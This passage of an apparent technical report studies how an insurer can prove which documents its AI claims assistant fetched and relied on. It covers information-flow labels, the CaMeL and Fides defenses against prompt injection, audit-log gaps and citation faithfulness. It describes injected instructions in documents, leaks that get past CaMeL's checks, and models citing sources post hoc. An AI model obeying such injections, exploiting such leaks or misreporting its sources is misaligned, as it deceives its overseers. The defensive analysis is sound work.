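Indirect paths are harder to find. If the claims assistant can send a question to the fraud analyst's automation, it can receive a summary of files that its own account can't open. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) points out that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths that a set of permissions implies. The remedy is to treat each agent and tool as a step on a route to data. The map of what the claims assistant can reach would then include whatever the fraud automation's account can read, marked "through the fraud automation". For a fixed set of permissions, this is a finite search. It becomes much harder if the systems can also create accounts or grant rights to one another. Denning cites a proof that, in general, there may be no procedure that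 can decide whether a right will leak to a given process.

The last step is to test the map. Someone signs in as the service account and tries to open a harmless test document in each store, including those the account shouldn't be able to access. Even a short test often finds mistakes that a long review of the permission tables missed.

### How the map goes wrong

Maps most often become wrong because permissions change after they are drawn. The error shows when the assistant opens a document that is not on the map. A subtler version of this problem involves the search index, the copy of the documents' text that a search tool keeps so that it can answer quickly. The index may also hold a copy of the permissions from its last update. If the insurer closes the migration site on Monday and the index does not update until Sunday, the assistant can still retrieve P6 until then. The sign of this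 problem is a passage in the search results from a file that the account can no longer open directly.

Web search removes the upper limit on the data an assistant can reach, because no one can list every page available to it. A page may also change after the assistant reads it and before an investigator does. An investigator can spot this problem from web addresses in the record of a run, or from a detail in the recommendation that no internal document contains. An operator who needs a bounded map can restrict the tool to a list of approved sites and save a copy of each page it returns.

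A feature that an update switches on usually leaves traces as well: a new application in the directory, a new tool in the assistant's instructions, or a sudden rise in the number of files an account opens. Annual reviews will miss the feature for months, so it is better to repeat the inventory after each major update and compare it with the previous one.

Unapproved AI use is the hardest fault to detect, because the data enters the system through a person. A handler might ask her private chatbot about a surveyor's report and paste the answer into the claim. The assistant then receives the chatbot's text as part of the handler's message. The map of the assistant's permissions is still accurate, but it doesn't show where that text came from. Sometimes the only clue is a paragraph that doesn't match the handler's usual writing.

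A correct map shows the limits of what the system could have fetched. Access logs are needed to establish what it did fetch, and the map can't show what influenced the result. The map is more useful for ruling documents out. If no path led to a document, the system could not have fetched it, and an investigator who can also rule out every other way the document could have entered the system can show that it had no influence.

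### Withholding data and separating systems

Proving that a document did *not* influence a decision is in some ways easier than proving that it did. Removing P6 and rerunning the claim gives only an estimate of its influence, which is subject to random variation and may miss the effect if a duplicate remains. But if P6 was never available in any form, its influence is zero, because the model would have received the same context whatever P6 contained.

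That last condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the insurer adds a filter that deletes notes about earlier claims from the search results. If the search picks its top 20 passages first and the filter then removes P6, the model receives 19 passages instead of 20, and P6 has taken the place of one that might have helped the household. The filter should therefore run before the ranking. It also should not choose what to remove by reading the contents, because if it removes only suspicious notes, a note's absence depends on whether it looked suspicious. An error message such as "access denied: suspected_fraud_2024" also passes on information. And withholding a field such as income still leaves the fields that correlate with it, such as postcode.

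The insurer could get a cleaner result by running its fraud work and its claims work as separate systems, with different accounts, stores, indexes and memories, and allowing nothing to pass from fraud to claims. Denning describes two early systems built on this principle. Each process had a clearance, and could read only data at or below that clearance and write only to places at or above it. This rule covers every route through the system's files, including those nobody had thought of, because a process with access to secret data cannot write anywhere less secret.

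Separation prevents the system from using the data even when it should affect the decision. If the fraud team learns that a household has claimed for the same kitchen floor with three insurers, the claims assistant will not have that information. Separation therefore suits data that must never affect the outcome, such as a rival client's legal advice, much better than it suits the fraud register.

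### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is meant to keep the guarantee while letting data mix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, contrasts it with ordinary access control, which either allows or denies a system's request to open something. Under information-flow control, each piece of data has a label, software copies the label onto anything made from that data, and a policy sets which labels are allowed at each destination.

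Denning gave the idea its mathematical form. Her model has storage objects (files or variables), processes, security classes, a rule for combining classes, and a relation that specifies which classes may flow into which. She defines a flow as occurring whenever information in one class affects the value of information in another, which is close to this report's definition of influence. In the notation of later papers, if a program computes a result from inputs $a_1$ to $a_n$ and stores it in $b$, the labels must satisfy

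$$L(a_1) \sqcup L(a_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup L(a_n) \sqsubseteq L(b)$$

The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "may flow to".

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A label is any subset of those three properties, and the join of two labels is their union. The insurer could do the same with *health* and *fraud*. The policy clause P1 has the empty label, a doctor's letter has {health} and an analyst's note has {fraud}. A recommendation made from P1 and the note has {fraud}, and one made from all three has {health, fraud}. If the insurer allows neither property in a refusal letter, the software blocks both recommendations from being used in one. The insurer can then argue that no data labelled *health* or *fraud* was used in any refusal letter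 it sends.

The order of labels has to form a lattice, which here means that any two labels have exactly one join, so the label for a mixture is never ambiguous. The join can't be lower than either input, because, as Denning points out, a program could then add zero to a secret number and call the sum public. It also shouldn't be higher than necessary, because if a store may receive both health data and fraud data, there is no reason under the model to refuse a mixture of the two.

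Labels can miss what Denning calls implicit flows, which reveal data without copying it. Her example is the instruction "if $a = 0$ then set $b$ to 0", where $b$ starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who later finds $b$ unchanged knows that $a$ was not zero, although the program never wrote to $b$. A year later, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning described a compiler check that can prove, before a program runs, that results labelled non-confidential do not depend on confidential inputs.

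A language model has no such program text to check. It turns the whole context into an answer in one long calculation, and nobody can directly read from it which passage influenced which word. The safe default is to give every answer the join of all the labels in the context. If the fraud note is among the eight passages, the entire recommendation is marked {fraud}, including the sentence that gives the household's address.

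### CaMeL and Fides

Two recent agent designs try to make this workable. Both address prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a document and the model obeys it. They therefore mainly label data as *trusted* or *untrusted*, and treat any mixture of the two as untrusted. They also use one model to plan and another to read, an arrangement called the dual-LLM pattern.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL, a system in which a planning model writes a short program from the user's request and never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the documents and returns values but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels. For the insurer, the program might fetch the policy and the surveyor's report, ask the quarantined model for the cause of the leak, compare it with the policy's exclusions and draft a letter.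 If a contractor's invoice contained the hidden sentence "pay this claim in full", it could corrupt the value returned for the cause but could not add a payment step to the program.

Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner see more than CaMeL does. The planner's context has a label, and if a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unopened, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context's label more restrictive and may rule out later actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say the main difference is that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools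 return, whereas a Fides plan can, though the context then becomes tainted.

Fides can also record how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a policy may let that bit affect an action because an attacker can't fit an instruction into it. This is a sensible defense against injection, but it doesn't show that the data had no influence. Whether to refuse the household's claim is a yes-or-no question, so one bit from the surveyor's report could determine the decision.

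Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks in four simulated workplaces. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
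| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

No attack got past the policies with the checks on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues emphasise how little Fides loses when the checks are turned on, between 4.5 and 16.2 points. For an organisation considering replacing an ordinary agent, the relevant comparison is between the top and bottom rows, which shows a fall of 46 points in banking and about 30 over all 97 tasks. The overall fall matches the upper figure that Kolluri and colleagues give for designs of this kind.

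Banking does badly because many of its tasks consist of reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Claims handling is probably closer to banking than to the workspace tasks, since the right next step depends on what the surveyor wrote. Better models help, though, and Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a later OpenAI model, instead of 41%. Both models are old by late 2026, so the losses may well be smaller now.

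Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind Fides, object to the comparison. They argue that in a bank, a person would have to approve each consequential step an ordinary agent takes. Using o3-mini and counting only tasks finished without any approvals, they found that the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, Fides 50.1% and their own new design 59.1%, so labels save work by that measure. The argument is strong for an organisation that really does review every action, but weaker for one whose reviewers approve whatever appears.

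Outside tests of CaMeL have produced very different results. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate in the banking tasks. The figures in *TraceGrant* (2026) are much higher. All four papers present competing designs, and researchers rarely tune a rival's system as well as their own, so an organisation should test CaMeL on its own work before using any of these numbers in a business case.

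The guarantees also have gaps. The property that Costa and colleagues prove covers direct flows of data but not what someone could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. They judged the stricter property too restrictive because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had accessed a secret. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. One is Denning's implicit flow again, in which a program leaves a public variable unchanged on the branch it takes, and the variable reveals a secret without ever receiving a label. The other comes from a loop outside the interpreter that retries a program after the policy blocks it. Each block or pass reveals one bit, and with enough retries a program can extract the whole secret. Wang and colleagues' catalogue still lists Fides as an unrefereed preprint, and they advise discounting conclusions in this area accordingly.

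### When nearly everything carries a label

The ordinary agent's drop from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking shows what happens when labels only accumulate. Once an untrusted email enters the context, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, and the agent can do very little. Security researchers call this label creep. It also makes decisions harder to investigate. If every recommendation the insurer issues is marked {health, fraud}, the mark no longer distinguishes claims where fraud data mattered from those where it sat unused in the prompt. Investigators can rule out the influence of data whose label is missing, but they can't tell from a label's presence whether the data had any influence.

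Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* how far better system design can reduce the problem. They simulated more than 9,000 tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls each, spread over groups of agents in different arrangements, and measured the share of calls that ended up labeled sensitive. The simulations used no language model. To represent memory, each simulated agent kept the highest label it had ever received.

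Giving all the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents always lowered the share of marked calls. So did adding agents and letting them talk directly rather than through a coordinator, because a coordinator that passes on one sensitive message is marked from then on. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about five percentage points higher with a central coordinator than in the ideal arrangement. Direct connections are harder to monitor, however, since the number of channels can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls marked. These results are for diagrams of agents, and Gregory and colleagues leave real workloads to future work, but the advice to isolate sensitive tools is easy to follow. The insurer could give only one small agent access to health records and have it answer narrow questions.

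Someone also has to remove labels, and every way of removing them weakens the proof. One way is for a person to endorse a document as trustworthy. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a single endorsement of an email containing ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals. But an endorsed document still influences the result as much as before, and its label no longer shows that influence, so the insurer should keep a record of each endorsement.

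Software can also estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the surplus labels on an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. That may be acceptable for security, but a missing label no longer proves that the data had no influence. Costa and colleagues describe a more promising method from earlier work, which identifies the passages that influenced the answer and then generates the answer again from those passages alone. If the insurer uses the second answer, it is using one that the model wrote without access to the discarded passages. Those passages can still have affected the selection, so the exclusion isn't perfect, but it rests on what was in the context rather than on a score.

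### Training and memory

All these methods control only data that enters while the system is running. Fides treats the model as trusted and public, so whatever the model learned in training carries no restrictive label. If the insurer had fine-tuned its model on ten years of refusals, including fraud cases, the fraud register's contents could still influence the next refusal, even with access to the register blocked and every document labelled correctly.

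Dates can sometimes rule out a document as training data. A model that finished training in 2025 can't have learned from a surveyor's report written in 2026. The earlier claim behind note P6 is old enough to have been in the training data, so to rule it out the insurer would need to know that neither it nor its vendor had used claim files for training. A contract that forbids such use is reasonable evidence but not proof, because the insurer is relying on the vendor's word.

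Memory is more within the insurer's control. Denning allowed for a process whose class depends on the history of what it has had access to, and an assistant with memory needs the same treatment. A note inherits the labels of everything that went into it and keeps them when the assistant reads it back months later. If an organisation adds labels to a system that is already running, the notes already in memory won't have any. Software that treats a missing label as harmless will then let through the summary of the withdrawn claims manual and the April note about damp on one estate. The insurer should either give old notes the most restrictive label to start with or delete them.

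None of this can be applied retroactively to the household's refusal, because P6 was already in the prompt. But the insurer can decide the claim again. It can close the migration site, rebuild the search index, start the assistant with an empty memory and give the file to a handler who has not read the first recommendation. If what the vendor says about training is true, the earlier claim can't have affected the new decision, even if no one ever establishes what effect it had on the first.

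## Recording what a system fetched and where it came from

The insurer needs records made at the time to show what its assistant opened for the household's claim. An investigator can't recreate them months later, because by then staff have edited documents, the search index has changed many times and the vendor may have retired the model.

### What one decision's record needs

A good record lets someone who wasn't there rebuild the context the model had, see how each item got into it and run the decision again. For the household's claim, the record would need these entries:

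| Entry | In the insurer's case | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release that wrote the recommendation | Is this the model the insurer still uses? |
| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token), length limit, any random seed | How much would repeated runs have varied? |
| Instructions | The standing instructions in full | Did the insurer tell the assistant to be strict? |
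| Search query | The words the assistant searched for | Why did the search find these passages? |
| Passages returned and kept | 20 passages in order of rank, with P1 to P8 marked as kept | Did the search miss a document, or did the software drop it afterwards? |
| Document version or hash | The edition of each file that the passage came from | Did the model read what the file contains today? |
| Tool results | The policy's start date, the weather record | Was a database reply wrong or empty? |
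| Memory read | Each note or summary loaded, and when the assistant wrote it | Did a withdrawn manual get in through a summary? |
| Output | The recommendation as the model wrote it | Did anyone edit it before it went out? |
| Human action | What the handler saw, changed and approved, and when | Who made the decision? |

Developers often leave the search query out of the record, although it can help explain the decision. An assistant usually writes its own query, and if it searches for "slow leak exclusion" before reading the surveyor's report, it will mostly find reasons to refuse the claim. The 12 passages that the software dropped are also worth recording. If a plumber's invoice was among them, the insurer needs to fix the step that trimmed the results, not the search.

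A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different string, so an insurer that saved the hash can later show whether the file it hands over is the one the assistant read. The insurer can't recover a deleted text from its hash, so it also needs either a document store that keeps old versions or a copy of the passage.

### Traces and spans

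Engineers usually keep these records as traces. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation with its start time, end time and named attributes. The trace for the household's claim might have one span for the whole run and, beneath it, spans for a search, a database lookup and the model call that produced the recommendation.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for such records. Its conventions for generative AI standardise attribute names so that one vendor's software can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice directs readers to a separate repository for the conventions, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. On 21 August, the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Attribute names may change again, so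 an organisation should record with each trace which version of the conventions its software follows.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the edition published before the move, describes what each kind of span can hold. A model-call span has separate attributes for the model the software requested and the model that generated the response, which can differ. It can also hold the temperature, the seed and the number of input and output tokens. A retrieval span identifies the data source and can list the search text and the documents found. A tool span records the tool's name and can include its input and output.

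By default, though, these spans contain no message content. The conventions make the instructions, the messages in both directions, the search text, the list of retrieved documents and the tool results "opt-in", so the software should record them only if someone turns them on. A default trace of the household's claim might show that the assistant searched the claims store at 10:42 and then sent a model 9,000 tokens, but it would not name any of the documents. Developers can easily overlook this because starting a trace takes so little work. Greptime (2026) shows one line of Python that starts tracing for OpenAI's software library, with a comment that developers must turn on content capture explicitly.

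The default makes sense because prompts are often long and sensitive, and the engineers who investigate slow responses don't need to read claimants' letters. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it on the span. That edition listed a common format for those references as a to-do item, so each organisation had to design its own link between the two stores.

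Even with every option on, a standard trace may not record enough for an investigator. The conventions require only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, with no version or hash, so if someone edits the file in November, October's trace will point to the November text. The insurer has to add the version itself. The conventions also let software shorten messages before saving them. An investigator can check for this by counting the tokens in the saved instructions, messages and tool descriptions and comparing the total with the input count on the span. If 9,000 tokens went in and the saved text comes to 6,000, part of the context is missing.

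Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces, say one in ten. This is enough to monitor response times, but it would leave nine households in ten with no trace of the decision about them. To address this, OpenTelemetry recommends that any routine for uploading content run whether or not the trace is in the sample. An insurer still has to install such a routine. It also has to record every part of the system, because a gateway that handles calls to the model does not capture searches or tool calls made inside the application, as Wang of TrueFoundry points out.

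### Reading a Copilot record

Many organisations didn't build their assistant and can't choose what it records. Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which work inside products such as Word and Teams, write an entry called CopilotInteraction to the customer's audit log for each exchange. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* shows two sample entries, both from December 2023.

One entry records a user asking Copilot something through Bing. It gives the user's account, the time and the region. The AccessedResources field lists one file, Document1.docx, with its identifier and its address on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. The file's "Action" is "Read". The entry also includes the file's sensitivity label, which an organisation uses to mark a file as, say, confidential. The label appears only as a long code, so an investigator needs the organisation's own list to identify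 it.

Microsoft explains that common values of the Action field also include "create" and "modify". A file that Copilot created in response to a request may be the result of the exchange and shouldn't count as one of its sources. Counting all the "accessed" files without checking this field can therefore mix inputs with outputs.

The Messages field holds two identifiers, one flagged as the user's prompt, but none of the text. For agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Microsoft saves the transcript separately, and the audit log has only the conversation's number. Another Microsoft product, for managing data security, tries to retrieve the text. The sample entry also shows that Copilot searched the web, but it lists no web pages. It includes the model's name but not its version, although the format has a field for it.

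So the entry covers perhaps half of the table above. An investigator learns who asked, when, and which file Copilot read, but she has to look elsewhere for the question, the answer, the passages and the version of the file, or do without them.

In the other sample, someone uses Copilot in Word, and AccessedResources is empty. The Contexts field, which describes where the user was at the time, names a file called AboutElephants.docx. Copilot may well have worked from the open document, but the entry doesn't show whether it did. A search of AccessedResources alone would miss the file. Entries may have become fuller since 2023, which an organisation can check by opening a test document and reading the resulting entry.

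The AccessedResources list shows only what Copilot accessed, though Microsoft's wording can suggest more. One of its pages defines the list as the resources Copilot "accessed" in response to a request, and the other as the files it "used". Copilot could have opened a file without putting any of it in the prompt, or put a passage in the prompt that made no difference to the answer. If the household's claim had gone through Copilot, the entry might list both the policy and the old handler's note as "Read", even if only one of them affected the outcome.

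### Testing whether the log is complete

If the log is complete, a file's absence from the list is evidence that the system didn't fetch it. In 2025 a fault left some Copilot file accesses out of the audit log, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. The article also reports that, according to Zack Korman, who reported the fault, Microsoft fixed it without telling customers. Customers can't find every fault like this, but they can measure how much their own log misses.

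The insurer could write 200 harmless documents, each containing an invented reference number, and place them in the stores its assistant can reach. Over a few days, staff ask the assistant once for the number in each document, and note the time, the account and the file. If the answer contains the right number, the assistant must have got it from the file, so the log should have an entry for that request. A colleague then exports the log and checks it for each request. She should count the requests that have an entry, not the total number of entries, because a single action in Copilot Studio can produce several.

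Suppose all 200 answers are correct and she finds entries for 194 of them. Completeness is 194/200, or 97%. Another 200 requests would give a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. With $\hat p = 0.97$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

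This gives a range of about 94% to 99%. If all 200 entries had turned up, the log could still be missing about 1.5% of accesses.

Whether recording 97% of fetches is enough depends on the question. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant opened a certain file. If she finds no entry for it in the log, her estimate should fall to about 3%, which is low enough for many purposes. But if a claim involves 20 fetches and the log misses each one independently with a 3% chance, the chance that it recorded all 20 is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%.

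Gaps in a log are rarely independent, so which six entries are missing matters more than the percentage. If all six came from the 30 requests for emails, the log recorded 80% of email accesses and may record every other kind. The requests should therefore cover every application, file type and kind of user. Microsoft warns that it does not log some Copilot Studio channels, and that it records conversations only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence.

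The insurer should repeat the test after major updates and repairs. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio failed to log certain administrative actions for at least four weeks in 2025, including some related to logging itself. Microsoft had fixed this by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four kinds of event it had reported were again not being logged consistently.

### From a passage back to its source

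A complete log would show the insurer that P6 and P7 went into the prompt, but not where their text came from. To find that out, the insurer has to join records from several systems. The trace has each passage's identifier, the search index records which file the passage came from and when the index was built, and the file store has the file's history. Engineers call this joined record data lineage.

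PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, provides a vocabulary for these joins. An entity is a thing, such as a passage, a file version or an index. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as an export or an index build. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, such as a contractor or a service account. PROV also defines relations between them. For example, an index build *used* a file and *generated* an index, and a passage *was derived from* a file.

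The insurer follows P6 and P7 back one step at a time:

| Step | P6 | P7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Two paragraphs from a text file | Two paragraphs from a scanned PDF |
| Document version | A file on the migration site, unchanged since 2021 | A file in the complaints folder, unchanged since 2020 |
| Index build | The last one before the claim | The same one |
| How the file got there | A contractor exported it from the old claims system | A clerk scanned a printout for a complaint |
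| Original source | A handler's memo of 2019 | The same memo |

The handler had written the memo to explain why the slow-leak exclusion applied to the earlier claim at the household's address. In 2022 the insurer decided that the handler had interpreted the exclusion too broadly, and withdrew the memo. Staff deleted the original from the claims system, but nobody knew about the contractor's copy or the clerk's scan. P6 and P7 are therefore both copies of a withdrawn memo.

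P6 and P7 are copies of the same memo, so the assistant had eight passages but only seven sources. One handler wrote the memo, and the insurer had since rejected that handler's reasoning, but the two copies could look like two handlers agreeing about the address. Testing whether P6 influenced the refusal therefore requires removing P7 as well. Comparing hashes would not have revealed the duplicate, because a text file and a scan of the same memo have different hashes.

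To find such duplicates across thousands of claims, software can compute the set $A(x)$ of all texts that each passage $x$ derives from, directly or through other texts. Two passages share an origin when $A(x) \cap A(y)$ is not empty. The search should follow only derivation links. If it also followed "used" and "generated" links, every passage would trace back to the same index build, and all eight would appear to share an origin.

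The joins depend on stable identifiers. Some search tools renumber their passages whenever they rebuild the index, so "passage 8,812" in October's trace may be a different text in November. Saving the build's identifier with the trace prevents this confusion, as long as the insurer also keeps the old index or a list of which passage each number referred to.

### A graph of the whole run

PROV describes how things came about. It has no relation for whether a passage justifies a claim, and only loose ones for whether a passage changed a decision. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues extends PROV into a graph of an agent's run. The graph has two kinds of node: artifacts with content, such as a passage or a tool's reply, and events with an actor and a time, such as a search. A typical log puts a tool call, its arguments and its result in one entry, but the graph separates the call from the result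 because only the result has content that someone can compare with a claim.

Nine relations connect the nodes. The survey groups them by the evidence needed to establish them:

| Family | Relations | How to establish them | In the household's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Read what the software recorded | The drafting step used P6 and generated the recommendation |
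| Content | Derive | Check whether one text is a reworking of another | P6 derives from the 2019 memo |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Remove or change something and run the step again | The recommendation may depend on P6 |
| Semantic | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Read both texts | The withdrawal notice invalidates the memo |

Wang and colleagues' meaning of "invalidate" fits the memo better than PROV's, in which invalidation ends an entity's existence. They use the word for a record that still exists but that nobody should rely on any more, which describes the two forgotten copies.

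The order of events is deliberately not among the nine relations, because order alone doesn't show where a piece of data came from. If an agent reads a web page and later sends an email, a plain log records both events in order, but the recipient's address might have come from the page, the user or the model.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that logging in finer detail, even down to individual tokens, will not produce a Depend-on link, because establishing one takes another run under changed conditions or a method that tracks how information flows. They would keep logging at the level of steps and spend the money on the means to rerun those steps, including the ability to restore an agent's earlier state, and on people who judge support by a fixed standard. The log still narrows what needs testing because, leaving aside what the model learned in training, any document that a step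 depended on should be among those it used. The insurer therefore has eight passages to test rather than 40,000 documents.

This advice is sound, except that the survey treats Use and Generate links as available from an ordinary call log. Such a log may not name the documents at all, for example under OpenTelemetry's default settings. An insurer whose log omits them should fix its logging before it pays for reruns.

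Wang and colleagues base their wider findings on 71 works, 24 of them from 2026, and report three gaps. Few of the systems they reviewed both record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults, enforcing rules and recovering from errors. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to outcome. Hardly any of the works report protecting their traces against later changes.

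The finding about benchmarks is the best supported, because the survey team computed it from its catalogue using a stated rule. The finding about systems is weaker, because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose. All three findings apply only to works the team could reach by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently checked the team's coding. Commercial products may do things that no paper describes, but a vendor who promises complete lineage would have trouble pointing to a public test that proves it.

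### Summaries break the chain

Lineage works well while systems copy text in recognisable pieces. When a model summarises, it writes new sentences that have no identifier and don't match any source word for word. The April note in the assistant's memory, "properties on this estate show long-term damp", might come from one surveyor's report or from nine. If the software saved only the note, nobody can trace it back to the faulty moisture meter.

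The software should record the link when the model writes the note, because the software can then identify everything in the context. It can save each input's identifier with the note, along with the run and the date. This produces too many links, since the model may have drawn on only two of 12 inputs. These links fit the survey's "candidate" status, which marks a possible but unconfirmed contribution of content. Candidate links are enough for staff to find and read every note that the faulty readings might have reached.

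The number of surplus sources grows each time the assistant summarises earlier notes. If it summarises five notes, each with 12 candidate sources, the new summary has up to 60. After a year, a note on one estate could list half the claims department's files, and the list would be nearly useless. The insurer could limit the growth by having the assistant write notes from original documents instead of old summaries. It could also ask the model to name the sources it used, but its answers are weak evidence.

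Overwriting does similar damage. Suppose the assistant revised the April note in June. Unless the memory store keeps numbered versions, an investigator looking at a refusal from May can only infer which wording the model read, perhaps from phrases in the recommendation.

### Protecting the record against changes

The insurer writes and stores the log, and may one day rely on it against the household. Wang and colleagues note that such a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. They distinguish records that software merely logs from tamper-evident records, in which later changes can be detected, and from attested records. Attestation generally means that an outside party or protected hardware certifies how the record was produced.

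A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries with hashes. Each entry $r_i$ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of text. If someone deletes P6 from entry 50, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later hash. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the insurer should send the latest hash every day to an outsider, such as its auditor. The insider would then have to change the auditor's copy as well.

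The chain protects only the entries it contains. If the software failed to log an access, or logged the wrong file, the chain preserves the mistake. It also does not help if someone turns logging off, as an administrator can do for a whole organisation's audit logs in Copilot Studio. A gap in the dates would reveal a long interruption, and an automatic nightly completeness test would catch a shorter one.

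### How long to keep the text

Different parts of a record are often kept for different lengths of time. Microsoft keeps audit entries for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only for customers who have switched on a paid feature. That is a few days short of the six months that the EU's AI Act will require for logs of high-risk systems, so a customer who relies on these entries should export them. Microsoft says customers can also set the retention period for the text of conversations to zero days, in which case the audit log will point to a transcript that no longer exists.

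Storage is rarely the main obstacle to keeping written material. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, with ten model calls per claim and 12,000 tokens per call. At about four bytes per token, that is about 48 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Much of it is repeated text, because the software resends the same passages to the model at every step.

Privacy is a much bigger concern, because those 48 gigabytes would put doctors' letters and bank details in one searchable place. Someone who could open only the home-insurance folder might find motor claims in the saved prompts. A log that only lists files has a drawback too. TonyRedmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, says good audit data is welcome, except to lawyers who may have to produce the listed files in a lawsuit.

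Storing references instead of copies reduces the problem. If the document store keeps old versions, the insurer can record only each passage's identifier, version, position and hash in the trace, and the access rules on the original file still apply. The insurer then has to save in full only the text that exists nowhere else, such as the handler's message, the tool results and the model's output. However, a clean-up of the document store can delete the passages the trace refers to without anyone noticing.

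When the insurer has to erase a letter, it can delete the text and leave the identifier and hash in the trace. An auditor can still see that the prompt contained a seventh passage, and can check a copy against the hash if the customer produces one. But nobody can rerun the original decision without the text, so if the insurer will need to know whether the letter changed the outcome, it has to test that before deleting the text.

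## Why citations and stated reasons do not prove use

The insurer's records show that P1 to P8 went into the prompt and that the recommendation cites P1 and P4. The software wrote the log as it ran, but the model generated "P1" and "P4" as text, token by token, like the rest of the recommendation. Nothing in that process ensures that the label after a sentence matches the passage the sentence came from, so the citations do not establish which passages the assistant relied on.

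*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved for the model, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The insurer can check the first condition in the saved prompt and the second by reading P1 and P4, but neither the prompt nor the passages can show whether the third is met.

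A citation can easily meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the search returns a page that names Berlin. A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite the page because it agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A model that took the answer from the page would produce the same text, so the text cannot show which happened. The assistant's citation of P1 has the same problem, since the model may have learned the usual slow-leak exclusion in training.

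### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation indirectly. If a citation reflects where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere in the context should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on real questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They took a short statement from each answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the question again.

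The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random. The figure rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from the relevant-but-uncited variant. It is the share of doctored cases in which the model cited the doctored document, excluding cases where the old statement did not reappear in the new answer. It does not mean that more than half of ordinary citations are false. The statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of reruns, so the 57% would fall to about 36% to 40% of all reruns if the excluded answers contained no such citations.

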